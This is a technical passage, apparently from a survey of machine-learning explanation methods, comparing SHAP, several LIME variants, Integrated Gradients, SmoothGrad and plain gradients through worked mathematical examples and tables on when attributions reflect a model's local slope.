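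Even within this restricted class, the SHAP value does not determine which side of the threshold the slope is on. Replacing the straight sides of h with parabolas, −5.86(|t| − 0.2)², keeps the background average at −1, to within rounding, and the slope now changes by at most 11.72 per unit. Adding 3t changes neither the SHAP value nor the curvature. The models with and without 3t therefore both have a SHAP value of 1, but their gradients are 3 and 0, on opposite sides of the threshold.

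In this example, the gradient is reliable only for moves of up to 0.04. At t = 0.5, the output of the model with parabolic sides and no 3t term has fallen by about 0.53, even though its slope at the input is 0. ReLU networks are harder still, because their slope jumps wherever two linear pieces meet. These kinks can be arbitrarily close to the input, so no δ is guaranteed to be safe without further knowledge of the network.

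### Wrong signs in a family of polynomials

Worst-case results do not show how often a simple reading fails. For this, Bilodeau and colleagues turn to a family of random models,

f(x) = axⁿ − x,

where n is a fixed whole number of at least 2 and a comes from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1 the slope is na − 1. If the background has mean zero, every complete and linear method gives the feature an attribution of a(1 − E Xⁿ) − 1. Proposition 3.10 states that if E Xⁿ is between 1/2 and 1, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs for between a quarter and a half of the models.

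When n = 2 and X is uniform on [−1.5, 1.5], E X² = 0.75 and the SHAP value is a/4 − 1, which is positive only if a is above 4. The slope, 2a − 1, is positive if a is above 1/2. The signs therefore disagree when a is between 1/2 and 4, which happens for about 31 per cent of the models. For example, when a = 1, the SHAP value is −0.75 and the slope is +1, and moving x from 1 to 1.1 raises the output from 0 to 0.11.

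A standard normal variable exceeds 4 only about three times in 100,000, so the SHAP value is negative for almost every model in this family. Its sign matches the slope's 69 per cent of the time, but a user who always guessed that the output falls would be right just as often.

In this case, the SHAP value does determine the slope. If φ = a/4 − 1, the slope is 8φ + 7, so anyone who knew the family and the background could calculate it exactly from φ. Theorem 3.3 does not apply because the family is too narrow to meet its second assumption. The example is evidence against the common practice of reading the sign of a SHAP value as a direction, but not evidence that the value contains no information about the slope.

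The proposition also requires the background mean to be zero, or at least not too close to the input. The published proof uses this condition, but the proposition as stated omits it. A single baseline at 0.85, for example, has a square of about 0.72, which is within the stated range, but the signs then disagree for only about 1.4 per cent of the models.

### Completeness and weak dependence

An older paper, *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019), identifies a conflict between the two kinds of explanation without using a hypothesis test. It considers piecewise linear models, which have the form w·x + b within each region of the input space. It calls an attribution weakly dependent on the input if it depends only on the weights w and bias b of the region containing the input, and so is constant within each region. The gradient meets this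 condition because it equals w.

Their definition of completeness is looser than the sum rule. It requires only that the attribution and the input together determine the output. With a baseline, the attributions at the input and the baseline must determine the difference in output between the two points.

They show that no attribution can satisfy both conditions in general. With D features, each region has D + 1 parameters (D weights and one bias), while an attribution has only D numbers. Two models with different weights and biases in the same region can therefore have the same attribution, which isn't enough to recover the outputs of both. This argument assumes that the attribution varies continuously with the weights, since a contrived code could pack D + 1 numbers into D. The result also has exceptions, such as networks without bias terms and cases where the baseline lies in the same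 region as the input.

Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate the conflict with a model that returns x₁ + 3x₂ if both features are at most 1, 3x₁ + x₂ if both are above 1, and 0 otherwise. The table lists their Integrated Gradients values for a baseline of (0, 0), the SHAP values for the same baseline, and the gradient.

| Input | Output | Gradient | Integrated Gradients | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 6 | (3, 1) | (2.5, 3.5) | (3, 3) |
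| (2, 2) | 8 | (3, 1) | (4, 4) | (4, 4) |
| (4, 4) | 16 | (3, 1) | (10, 6) | (8, 8) |

All three inputs lie in the same linear region, where the output is three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂. But Integrated Gradients ranks x₂ first at the input nearest the baseline, ranks x₁ first at the furthest, and gives a tie at the one in between. This is because the path from the baseline starts in the other region, where x₂ has the steeper slope, and that part of the path affects the ranking less as the input moves further away. SHAP divides the output equally at all three inputs because changing either feature alone from its baseline value to its value at the input gives an output of 0.

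The conflict disappears if an explanation can contain more numbers. For a ReLU network, Srinivas and Fleuret show that

f(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σₖ bₖ ∂f/∂bₖ,

where the second sum runs over all the biases in the network. Their "full-gradient" reports the gradient together with the individual terms of the second sum. It is both complete and weakly dependent, but it needs an extra number for every bias, and a large network has a great many.

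Bilodeau and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that methods that are also linear cannot even come close to weak dependence. If one did, a user could infer something about the weights and do better than guessing.

### What the theorem implies for trained models

Theorem 3.3 rules out a guarantee, but it does not show that SHAP misleads users about most real models. Training favours some functions over others, and the output of a network trained on loan data may never be flat at one applicant and fall steeply on either side. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that structure from the training data or the learning algorithm might help, so they also tested trained networks. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost all of their experiments.

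Even if the theorem holds, SHAP values could still be a guide to slopes in models that are better behaved. Relying on them this way requires separate evidence about the model, because the attribution is the same whether or not the model is well behaved.

Even when a model's steepness is limited, its SHAP value does not determine its local slope. Bilodeau and colleagues note that their proof still works if the models are piecewise linear with bounded slopes. If no slope in the example may exceed 1, the models 0.16h(t) + 0.5t and 0.16h(t) − 0.5t are both allowed. Both have a SHAP value of 0.16, but their slopes at the input are 0.5 and −0.5. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, also report that problems with SHAP persist in regression models with limited steepness, though they judge the scores by a criterion other than the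 local slope.

Some SHAP values become informative under such a limit. With slopes of at most 1, no model in the example can have a SHAP value above 0.5, and a value just below 0.5 requires the output to fall at close to the maximum rate over most of the range on both sides of the input. A user who saw this value could rule out a large increase at 0.2. The theorem still holds because its guarantee must also cover models with ordinary SHAP values.

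*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) examines how much a user must already know about a model to learn anything further from an explanation. It starts with all the models that the user considers possible and that give the observed prediction. It calls an explanation informative if keeping only the models that match it leaves a less complex set, where complexity means how well the set can fit random labels. This criterion concerns the model's behaviour over the whole input space, not just its local slope.

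By this standard, the gradient can fail as well. Günther and colleagues prove that it is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function with outputs between −1 and 1, because such a function can have any slope at the input and then change direction immediately. The gradient is uninformative even for functions that follow a straight line except for tiny, steep wiggles. Limiting only the model's steepness does not make the gradient informative, but limiting both its steepness and its curvature does. Proposition 3.5 requires this kind of limit. If only the steepness is limited, the explanation is still informative when whoever supplies the gradient also certifies that it changes only slowly within a stated distance of the input.

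SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. Its values at an input depend only on the average output and on the outputs at points that share at least one feature value with that input. A deep enough tree can fit any sample of points that share no feature value with the input, using tiny regions that contain only such points, without changing the SHAP values. SHAP is also uninformative for additive models built from deep trees, even though it recovers each feature's contribution exactly in an additive model.

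Completeness makes SHAP informative for trees of limited depth. Subtracting the sum of the SHAP values from the prediction gives the model's average output, and a shallow tree with a known average is less able to fit arbitrary data. But the average does not determine the slope. The first three models in the opening table all average −1, and their slopes are 0, 3 and −3.

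## When LIME approximates the gradient and when it does not

The theorem on complete and linear methods does not cover LIME. Whether LIME recovers a slope depends on how it draws its samples and what it fits to them, and three procedures share the name. Gaussian LIME adds random noise to numerical features and fits a linear model to their values. Binned LIME, the default for tabular data, fits its linear model only to whether each feature stays in the same bin. On/off LIME, used for images and text, removes patches or words and fits a linear model to the resulting changes in output.

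### Gaussian LIME and the average gradient

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) proved in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* that Gaussian LIME, in its simplest form, estimates the same quantity as SmoothGrad. This form draws samples *a* from a normal distribution centred on *x*, with standard deviation *σ* in every feature. It weights all samples equally and fits *w·a + b* to the model's outputs by least squares, without a penalty.

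With many samples, the fitted slope for feature i is the covariance of the feature with the output, divided by the variance of the feature:

wᵢ = cov(aᵢ, f(a)) / σ².

The slopes separate in this way because the noise in one feature is independent of the noise in the others.

Stein's lemma turns the covariance into an average derivative. Take a single feature and let p be the normal density around x. Its derivative is p′(a) = −(a − x) p(a) / σ², so (a − x) p(a) = −σ² p′(a). Substituting this into the covariance and integrating by parts gives

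cov(a, f(a)) = ∫ (a − x) f(a) p(a) da = −σ² ∫ f(a) p′(a) da = σ² ∫ f′(a) p(a) da.

The boundary terms vanish as long as f does not grow too fast, because the density falls to zero so quickly. With several features, the same steps apply to one feature at a time, averaged over the rest. Dividing by σ² leaves

wᵢ = E[∂f/∂aᵢ (a)].

The fitted slope is therefore the gradient averaged over the sampling distribution, which SmoothGrad also estimates when it uses the same noise. LIME estimates this average using only the model's outputs. If the gradient is continuous around x, the average approaches the gradient at x as σ shrinks.

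How small σ must be depends on the model. For f(x) = sin(5x), the slope at x = 0 is 5, but the average of the derivative 5cos(5a) over the samples a is 5exp(−12.5σ²).

| Width σ | Fitted slope | Share of output variance the line explains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.99 | over 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 4.41 | 0.99 |
| 0.3 | 1.62 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.00002 | below 0.001 |

At width 1, the samples cover several waves, so the rises and falls almost cancel. More samples would not help, because 0.00002 is the exact slope for that width. With only 200 samples, random error of about 0.05 would hide a slope that small.

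The poor fit at width 1 is a useful warning here, but LIME can fit poorly and still return the right slope. For a quadratic function, the effects of curvature on the two sides of x cancel, so Gaussian LIME returns the exact slope at any width. In the insurance example, x₁ − x₂² at (16, 4), it gives (1, −8) for every σ, while the SHAP value of x₂ was −3 or +12 depending on the background.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the equivalence on small neural networks trained on simulated data and on records of company bankruptcies and online shopping. The average distance between the LIME and SmoothGrad explanations fell as the number of samples grew. The two agreed closely at about 100 samples, far fewer than the theoretical bounds require. SmoothGrad converged faster than LIME, and both converged faster at smaller widths.

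However, these tests compare LIME with SmoothGrad, not with the gradient at the input. The main runs used σ = 1, and the features in the two real datasets were scaled to a standard deviation of 1, so each neighbourhood in those datasets was about as wide as the data. As the sine example shows, both methods can agree on an average that is far from the local slope.

A smaller width σ can also make explanations less stable. Agarwal and colleagues prove an upper limit on how fast the explanation can change between neighbouring inputs, and this limit grows in proportion to 1/σ. A wide neighbourhood gives stable explanations partly because it averages away local changes in the slope. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, also prove that an auditor who sees only predictions and explanations needs more data as the neighbourhoods shrink.

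### Models with jumps

Agarwal and colleagues state their theorem for any function, but the integration by parts fails if the output jumps. Suppose f is 1 for positive inputs and 0 otherwise. Its derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump, so SmoothGrad returns 0. The least-squares slope is about 0.4/σ at x = 0, which grows without limit as σ shrinks, but only about 0.004/σ at 3σ from the jump.

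Gaussian LIME can therefore detect nearby steps in a random forest or other tree ensemble, where the gradient is useless. For these models, the size of its coefficient depends on σ even in the limit, so the coefficient does not estimate any slope.

A jump in the output along one feature can also distort the coefficient of another. The step model returns 2x₂² when x₁ is positive and −x₂² otherwise, so at x₁ = −0.2 and x₂ = 2 its slope in x₂ is −4. But with σ = 1, about 42 per cent of the samples fall on the other side of the step, where the slope in x₂ is positive, and the fitted slope is +1.05. Reducing σ to 0.1 brings the fitted slope to −3.7.

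Ghalebikesabi and colleagues observed this error when they fitted a linear model to samples weighted by distance from the input. The model gave x₂ a positive attribution whenever x₁ was between −0.4 and 0.

### Kernel weights, penalties and feature selection

LIME software usually adds a penalty to the simple form above and weights samples by their closeness to the input. For example, *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) weights 200 Gaussian samples with a Gaussian kernel of width 0.1 and uses ridge regression, which penalises the sum of the squared coefficients.

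Gaussian closeness weights preserve LIME's link to the gradient. If the samples have standard deviation s and the weights are exp(−‖a − x‖² / 2ν²), the weighted samples behave like draws from a narrower normal distribution with variance s²ν²/(s² + ν²). With s = 1 and ν = 0.1, the standard deviation of this narrower distribution is just under 0.1.

The average weight of a sample shrinks rapidly as the number of features grows. For those values of s and ν, it is about 0.1 with one feature but about 10⁻¹⁰ with ten. Almost all of 200 samples would then have negligible weight, and the fit would depend on the one or two closest to the input. *Regional Explanations* (2026) identifies the choice of kernel width, especially in high dimensions, as a significant problem for LIME. Drawing the samples at the intended width from the start avoids wasting them.

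A ridge penalty shrinks real slopes. If the fit minimises the mean squared error plus λ times the sum of squared coefficients, Agarwal and colleagues' formula for equal widths becomes

wᵢ = σ² / (σ² + λ) × E[∂f/∂aᵢ (a)].

For the sine function with σ = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, the penalty lowers the coefficient from 4.41 to 2.21. Narrowing the neighbourhood increases the shrinkage. At σ = 0.01, the average slope is 4.99 but the coefficient is only 0.05. With this penalty, no width gives a coefficient above about 2.6. The coefficient therefore approaches the gradient only if λ shrinks faster than σ² as the neighbourhood narrows.

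When every feature has the same sampling width, ridge shrinks all the coefficients by the same factor and preserves their order. When the widths differ, it shrinks the coefficients more for features that vary less. Ridge also shrinks coefficients more where few samples have substantial weight. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues found in an experiment that the local ridge fit gave x₂ an attribution close to zero at large values of x₁, although the true slope there was 8. They think this happened because there were few samples in that region.

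Some versions of LIME use the lasso, which penalises the absolute size of the coefficients. With independent Gaussian samples, the lasso moves every coefficient towards zero by λ/(2σ²) and sets those with a smaller absolute size to zero. At σ = 0.1 and λ = 0.05, the cut-off is 2.5, so a feature with a slope of 2 gets a coefficient of zero. LIME can also select a fixed number of features before fitting. For the model 3x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃, a limit of two features normally assigns zero to x₃, although raising x₃ by 1 always raises the output by 1.

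### The default version with bins

Garreau and von Luxburg worked out the coefficients of binned LIME exactly for a linear model, f(x) = a·x + b, with normally distributed samples and no penalty:

βⱼ = −aⱼθⱼ / (αⱼ(1 − αⱼ)).

Here αⱼ is the weighted share of samples in the bin of xⱼ, and −θⱼ/αⱼ is the distance from the centre of all the weighted samples to the average of those in the bin. The samples outside the bin must balance those inside, so their average lies θⱼ/(1 − αⱼ) from the centre. Subtracting one distance from the other gives a simpler reading:

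βⱼ = aⱼ × (average of feature j inside the bin − average outside it).

Garreau and von Luxburg describe LIME's coefficients as proportional to the partial derivatives, which is correct for each feature separately, but the factor differs between features and can be negative. In their example, a model with ten features returns 10x₁ − 10x₂. The coefficients of x₁ and x₂ are about 11.4 and −4.1, although the two slopes have the same size. The eight unused features get coefficients of zero, apart from sampling noise. They advise against reading much into the magnitudes of the coefficients.

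The factor can also be zero. Changing the kernel width from 1 to 0.53 made the coefficient of x₂ vanish, while x₁ kept a non-zero coefficient. The width sets how quickly a sample's weight falls with its distance from x, so it affects both averages in the formula.

LIME can give a feature a negative coefficient even when increasing that feature always raises the output. Suppose a single feature has a standard normal distribution and a slope of 10, and x = 0.5, which lies in the bin from 0 to 0.67. The coefficient is about +1.3 at a kernel width of 1, zero at a width of 0.69, and about −1.1 at a width of 0.5. The sign changes because x is closer to the upper edge of the bin than to the lower edge, so a narrow kernel gives most of the weight outside the bin to values just above it. LIME then compares x mainly with higher values, which have higher outputs.

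If the kernel width is even smaller, nearly all the weight falls on samples in the same bins as x. The surrogate then has no variation to fit and becomes a constant. Narrowing the kernel therefore does not make binned LIME converge to the gradient, although it does for Gaussian LIME.

Garreau and von Luxburg tested a smooth nonlinear regression model trained on Boston house prices. Its LIME coefficients roughly matched the formula when aⱼ in the formula was replaced with the estimated partial derivative at the input. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) later gave explicit large-sample coefficients for the default implementation in terms of its settings and certain average outputs of the model.

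### One explanation for a whole bin

Unlike Garreau and von Luxburg's analysis, the default implementation measures a sample's closeness to x by counting how many of its features fall outside the bins of x, ignoring how far outside they are. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues give the example of an input (1, 1, 1) and two samples, (1, 1, 10000) and (1, 2, 2). If 2 and 10000 both fall outside the input's bins, (1, 1, 10000) receives more weight because only one of its features is outside.

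The input therefore affects the calculation only through the bins it occupies. Two inputs that share every bin get samples from the same distribution, encoded as zeros and ones and weighted in the same way, so their attributions differ only by sampling noise, even though the gradient may vary a great deal between them. Conversely, two almost identical inputs on either side of a bin edge can get very different attributions.

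For a linear model without a penalty, the default weights are the same, with respect to a given feature, for all its values inside the bin, and the same for all its values outside, so the kernel width does not affect the average inside or outside the bin. In the credit-score model, each extra point lowers the predicted risk of default by 0.1 percentage points. If the scores are normally distributed with mean 650 and standard deviation 50, the quartile edges are about 616, 650 and 684.

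| Credit score | Slope | SHAP value | Binned LIME coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | −0.1 | +5 | +8.5 |
| 620 | −0.1 | +3 | +2.2 |
| 640 | −0.1 | +1 | +2.2 |
| 700 | −0.1 | −5 | −8.5 |

The LIME coefficients behave like coarse contributions. An applicant in the lowest quartile gets +8.5 because the average score in her bin is about 85 points below the average outside it. As with SHAP, she could misread the positive number as a reason not to raise her score. In any additive model, the LIME coefficient is the average height of the feature's curve inside the bin minus its average height outside.

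The constant attributions that Ghalebikesabi and colleagues found in the step model have the same cause. The step at x₁ = 0 coincides with the middle quartile edge, so two bins lie on each side. When x₁ is in either positive bin, LIME compares that bin with the other positive bin and the two negative ones. The attribution is therefore the same in both positive bins, however close x₁ is to the step. Neighbourhood SHAP, in contrast, gave x₁ a smaller attribution farther from the step.

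The default kernel width also weakens the preference for similar samples. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) gives this width as three quarters of the square root of the number of features. At that width, under the closeness formula given earlier, a sample outside x's bin on every feature still receives 17 per cent of the maximum weight. The paper reports that, in tests on diabetes and wine data, LIME with this width fitted the model less closely than the two rival methods.

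More samples do not solve such problems. In *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026), two rival methods had lower error with 100 samples than LIME had with 100,000 on all four benchmarks. Other methods change which points count as nearby. Sarpong and Commey describe MAPLE, which fits a local linear model to training examples weighted by how a tree ensemble groups them with x. They treat locality as a modelling assumption about which input changes are relevant, not only as geometric distance.

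### Removing words and image patches

On/off LIME measures what happens when part of the input disappears. If it samples all the on-off patterns equally often and weights them by Euclidean distance, the unpenalised coefficient of part i is an average of differences:

βᵢ = E[f(part i on, others as sampled) − f(part i off, others as sampled)].

The closeness weights are larger for patterns in which most of the other parts are present. As the kernel narrows, part i's coefficient approaches f(x) minus the output with only part i removed. This difference is a finite effect whose size depends on what replaces the missing part. A narrower kernel reduces the influence of patterns with several missing parts, but the coefficient still measures the effect of removing a part rather than changing it slightly.

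For the product x₁x₂ in the first section, removing x₁ changes the output by 1 if x₂ is on and by 0 if x₂ is off. The coefficient of 0.73 at σ = 1 is therefore the weighted share of patterns in which the other feature is on.

Removing a feature can leave the output unchanged even where the function is steep. At x = 2π/5, or about 1.26, sin(5x) is zero and its slope is 5. If "off" means setting x to zero, the output is zero with or without the feature, so on/off LIME gives a coefficient of exactly zero at every kernel width. Gaussian LIME with σ = 0.1 gives 4.41 at the same input.

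*What does LIME really see in images* derives LIME's large-sample coefficients for linear image models. To get a patch's coefficient, multiply each pixel's value by its weight in the model and add up the results over the patch. This is the change in output from setting the whole patch to zero. For smooth models, the paper finds that LIME's results resemble Integrated Gradients summed over each patch. Integrated Gradients is computed from gradients, but it measures contributions relative to a baseline.

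Binned LIME also gives more weight to patterns that keep most features in place, which can bring its attributions closer to the effect of changing one feature alone. For example, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues tested LIME and SHAP on the earlier model, which returns x₃ if x₁ or x₂ is above 1, at the input where changing x₁ or x₂ alone has no effect. LIME gave x₁, x₂ and x₃ attributions of 0.028, 0.018 and 0.624, while SHAP gave 0.090, 0.090 and 0.819. LIME's attributions for the two redundant features were closer to zero, but its attribution for x₃ was still well below the slope of 1.

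### Binning a feature before the explanation

In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) compared SHAP and Gaussian LIME in a controlled experiment that shows what a wide local fit can miss. Patel trained a random forest of 200 trees on the Adult census dataset to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then kept the model fixed. Before each prediction, Patel replaced the person's age with the midpoint of its age bin, using 3, 5 or 10 bins with either equal widths or about equal numbers of people.

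Patel explained the same 120 predictions in every condition, with three repeats for SHAP and five for LIME. In the main runs, Patel switched off LIME's binning because it would have binned age even in the unchanged condition. With binning off, the LIME coefficient is a fitted slope per standard deviation of age, while the SHAP value is a contribution in units of probability.

Both explainers sample at random, so their results vary even if nothing changes. Patel measured this noise by explaining the unchanged model repeatedly with different random seeds. The table gives the median change in the attribution of age, divided by that explainer's noise.

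| Binning of age | SHAP, change relative to noise | LIME, change relative to noise |
|---|---|---|
| 3 bins of equal width | 59.4 | 3.2 |
| 5 bins of equal width | 9.1 | 0.59 |
| 10 bins of equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 |
| 3 quantile bins | 17.0 | 1.15 |
| 5 quantile bins | 9.9 | 0.99 |
| 10 quantile bins | 2.4 | 0.10 |

Binning changed SHAP's attribution of age by more than its noise in all six conditions, but changed LIME's by more than its noise in only two. Binning may still have affected LIME where the ratio of change to noise was below 1. Each comparison used the same random samples with and without binning, so it could detect changes smaller than the difference between two separate runs.

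The ranking of features hardly changed for either method, and the top three typically stayed the same. Only 0.8 to 5.8 per cent of predictions changed class, but 45 to 94 per cent of the people had a large change in the SHAP value of age without a change in predicted class.

LIME's smaller response does not show that it tracked the model more accurately. For SHAP, binning age before the prediction is exactly equivalent to explaining the original model with binned ages in both the input and the background. This is not true of LIME, which fits a straight line to the original ages even though, as age varies, the model's output changes only at bin edges.

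A staircase function with steps of width 1 and height 1 has zero slope except at the jumps. Gaussian LIME with σ = 1 nevertheless gives a slope of 1.00, the same as for the straight ramp the staircase follows, and its line explains about 92 per cent of the variance. A wide fit can therefore look accurate while missing the steps altogether. With σ = 0.1, the fitted slope is close to zero in the middle of a step and about 4 at an edge.

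Patel's measurements of fit are consistent with this. The median share of variance that LIME's surrogate explained stayed between 0.543 and 0.545 in all conditions, including those where the age coefficient changed by more than the noise. Switching the default binning back on raised the median to about 0.62, but the coefficients then compared bins instead of estimating slopes.

Patel offers two other possible reasons for the difference between the methods. SHAP values must add up to the gap between the prediction and the average, so any change in that gap has to appear in some feature's value, whereas LIME's intercept can absorb it. LIME also varies 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between repeats, which may hide a real effect. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, and it covers only one feature, one dataset and one type of model. Patel proposes repeating it with narrower kernels. If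 the wide fit is smoothing over the steps, LIME should begin to respond once its neighbourhood is narrower than a bin.

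## Where gradients miss effects that additive attributions register

The gradient has blind spots of its own, and the simplest occurs when the output levels off. Consider a network with one input and one ReLU unit:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

The function f(x) = min(x, 1) equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 its gradient is zero, although the output is 1 higher than at the baseline x = 0. SHAP assigns the feature f(2) − f(0) = 1. Integrated Gradients also assigns 1, because it multiplies the distance from the baseline, 2, by the average gradient along the path, which is 1/2 (the gradient is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second).

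### Saturation

A model's output is saturated in a feature when it is flat around the feature's present value but would change if the feature changed by more. In a credit model, for example, additional income above $60,000 might not lower the predicted risk any further. For an applicant who earns $90,000, the gradient with respect to income would then be zero, but her predicted risk would rise if she lost half her income.

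| x | Slope | SHAP and Integrated Gradients, baseline 0 | Effect of lowering x by 1 | Effect of lowering x to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

At x = 2, the slope of zero correctly predicts no change in the output if x increases by any amount or decreases by up to 1, but it misses the drop below x = 1. The SHAP value gives the exact drop from resetting x to the baseline, but it is the same at 1.5, 2 and 5, so it does not show how far x can fall before the output starts to drop. The SHAP value is also nonzero only because the baseline is below 1. With a baseline of 1.5, it would be zero at x = 2.

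With two features, saturation can hide an effect even when each feature is changed by a large amount on its own. The model 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) returns 1 at (1, 1) and 0 at (0, 0). The gradient at (1, 1) is (0, 0), and setting either feature to 0 leaves the output at 1 because the other feature is enough to keep it there. Only setting both to 0 lowers it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients with baseline (0, 0) each assign (1/2, 1/2), which correctly attributes the output to the two features together. On/off LIME with σ = 1 gives each feature 0.27, which falls towards zero as the kernel narrows.

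### Why the gradient violates "Sensitivity"

Sundararajan and colleagues used the one-ReLU network to motivate their Sensitivity axiom. The axiom requires a feature to receive a nonzero attribution if changing it alone from its baseline value changes the output. The gradient violates this axiom because it is zero at x = 2. They argue that the same problem makes gradients highlight irrelevant pixels in real images, such as a photograph of a fireboat.

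The gradient correctly measures the local slope, but the Sensitivity axiom concerns the difference between two points that may be far apart. At x = 2, a model that always returns 1 has the same output and gradient as the ReLU network. Sensitivity requires a nonzero attribution for the network, and its companion axiom requires a zero attribution for the constant model. So no rule that uses only the output and gradient at the input can satisfy both axioms.

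With a single baseline, SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy Sensitivity, which requires a feature to receive a nonzero attribution if changing it alone from its baseline value changes the output. Features that keep their baseline values receive zero attribution, so completeness assigns the entire difference in output to the feature that changed. This guarantee does not hold for a background of many inputs, where the applicant's average credit score still receives zero attribution.

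The axiom also does not apply when several features differ from the baseline. For min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), Integrated Gradients assigns (1, 0), which here equals the gradient, while SHAP assigns (1/2, 1/2). Integrated Gradients gives x₂ no credit, even though setting x₂ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, call the choice between the two answers somewhat subjective.

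Two other methods, DeepLIFT and Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, deal with saturation by replacing derivatives inside the network with differences over a large step from a baseline, which can cross a flat region. However, the chain rule, which lets backpropagation combine derivatives from layer to layer, does not generally hold for such differences, so two networks that compute the same function can receive different attributions. Integrated Gradients avoids this because it uses true derivatives.

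### Step functions and tree ensembles

A decision tree sends each input through threshold tests to a leaf and returns the constant stored there. The slope of its output is zero inside every leaf and undefined at the thresholds. A random forest averages many trees, which makes the steps in the output smaller and more numerous but leaves the slope at zero almost everywhere. The gradient therefore does not show which features affect the forest's prediction.

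Suppose a tree predicts a 20 per cent risk of default for credit scores below 660 and 8 per cent for all others. For an applicant at 655, the gradient is zero, but five more points would cut the predicted risk by 12 percentage points. If half the background data lies on each side of the threshold, the average prediction is 14 per cent and her SHAP value is +6 percentage points. As in the earlier step model, this value does not show how close she is to the threshold, since an applicant at 560 also gets +6.

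Integrated Gradients does not help with trees. Along the path from a baseline of 700 to her score of 655, the derivative is zero wherever it exists, so the attribution is zero even though the predictions at those two scores differ by 12 points. Sundararajan and colleagues prove completeness only for continuous functions, so this does not contradict their result. Galinkin (2022), in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*, notes that SmoothGrad works only for differentiable models, whereas SHAP has a version built for trees, Tree SHAP.

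### Fluctuating gradients

Even a gradient that exists everywhere can be useless for changes of a practical size. The function

f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x)

never differs from x by more than 0.01. Its slope, 1 + 10cos(1000x), nevertheless swings between −9 and 11 and completes a cycle every 0.006 units. Near x = 1.002 the slope is −9, although raising x by 0.1 raises the output by about 0.1. SHAP and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero both assign about 1.

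Deep networks can behave similarly. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) reports that ReLU networks for images have sharp transitions and sometimes rely on individual pixels, which makes their gradients noisy. Popular remedies smooth the explanation by, in effect, explaining a simpler surrogate of the network. The paper measures the resulting loss of faithfulness, which it calls the explanation gap.

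In the example, SmoothGrad with noise of width 0.01 returns a slope of 1.00, which predicts the effect of a change of 0.1 well. But a change of 0.0005 lowers the output by 0.0043, where the smoothed slope predicts a small rise and the plain gradient predicts a drop of 0.0045. The noise must also be wide enough to cover the ripples. At a width of 0.001, SmoothGrad still returns a slope of −5.1.

### What SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients repair

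SmoothGrad is much better suited to fluctuating gradients than to saturation, though Galinkin describes it as a response to both. It can register an effect beyond a flat region only if the noise carries some samples past that region. For the ReLU network at x = 2, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 puts 16 per cent of the samples below 1, where the slope is 1, so SmoothGrad returns 0.16. At x = 5 almost no samples fall below 1, and it returns 0.00003.

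Even then, 0.16 is the average slope in a neighbourhood whose size the user chose, not the slope at the input or the effect of any particular change. Gaussian LIME with the same noise estimates the same number.

Integrated Gradients can handle saturation however far the input is from the region where the output changes, as long as the path from the baseline crosses that region. The ripples in the sine example also cancel along the path. Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 gradient evaluations are enough in practice, far fewer than the evaluations an exact Shapley calculation would need for an image with thousands of pixels.

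Integrated Gradients measures how much each feature contributed to the change in output along a straight path from the baseline, but this value does not determine the local slope. A user who wants to know whether slightly increasing a feature would raise the output still needs the gradient.

### Units and the choice of output

Changing a feature's units rescales its slope but not its SHAP value, so it can change how features rank by slope. Suppose the predicted risk falls by 0.1 percentage points per point of credit score and by 0.0002 percentage points per dollar of income. Credit score then ranks far ahead by size of slope. If the bank records income in thousands of dollars instead, the income slope becomes −0.2 percentage points per thousand dollars, and income ranks first.

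Integrated Gradients does not depend on a feature's units either. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) calls this property Affine Scale Invariance. It requires attributions to stay the same when someone shifts or stretches a feature's units and adjusts the model, input and baseline to match. Stretching the units multiplies the distance from baseline to input by some factor and divides the derivative by the same factor, so their product does not change.

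A common shortcut, multiplying the gradient by the feature's value, meets only half of this requirement. Rescaling the feature doesn't change the product, but shifting its zero point does. For example, 20 °C and 293 K are the same temperature, but their products differ by a factor of almost 15. The shortcut also doesn't solve the saturation problem, since any value multiplied by a zero gradient is zero.

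The choice of output matters too. Many classifiers first compute a logit z, a score without upper or lower limit, and then convert it into a probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). By the chain rule,

∂p/∂xᵢ = p(1 − p) × ∂z/∂xᵢ.

If the slope of the logit z with respect to a feature is 1, the slope of the probability p is 0.25 at z = 0 but only about 0.0025 at z = 6, where p is 0.9975. A confident prediction can therefore look almost insensitive to every feature, even when the logit responds strongly. The factor p(1 − p), which converts logit slopes to probability slopes, is the same for all features of a single input, so it doesn't change their ranking by slope, but it does change comparisons between inputs.

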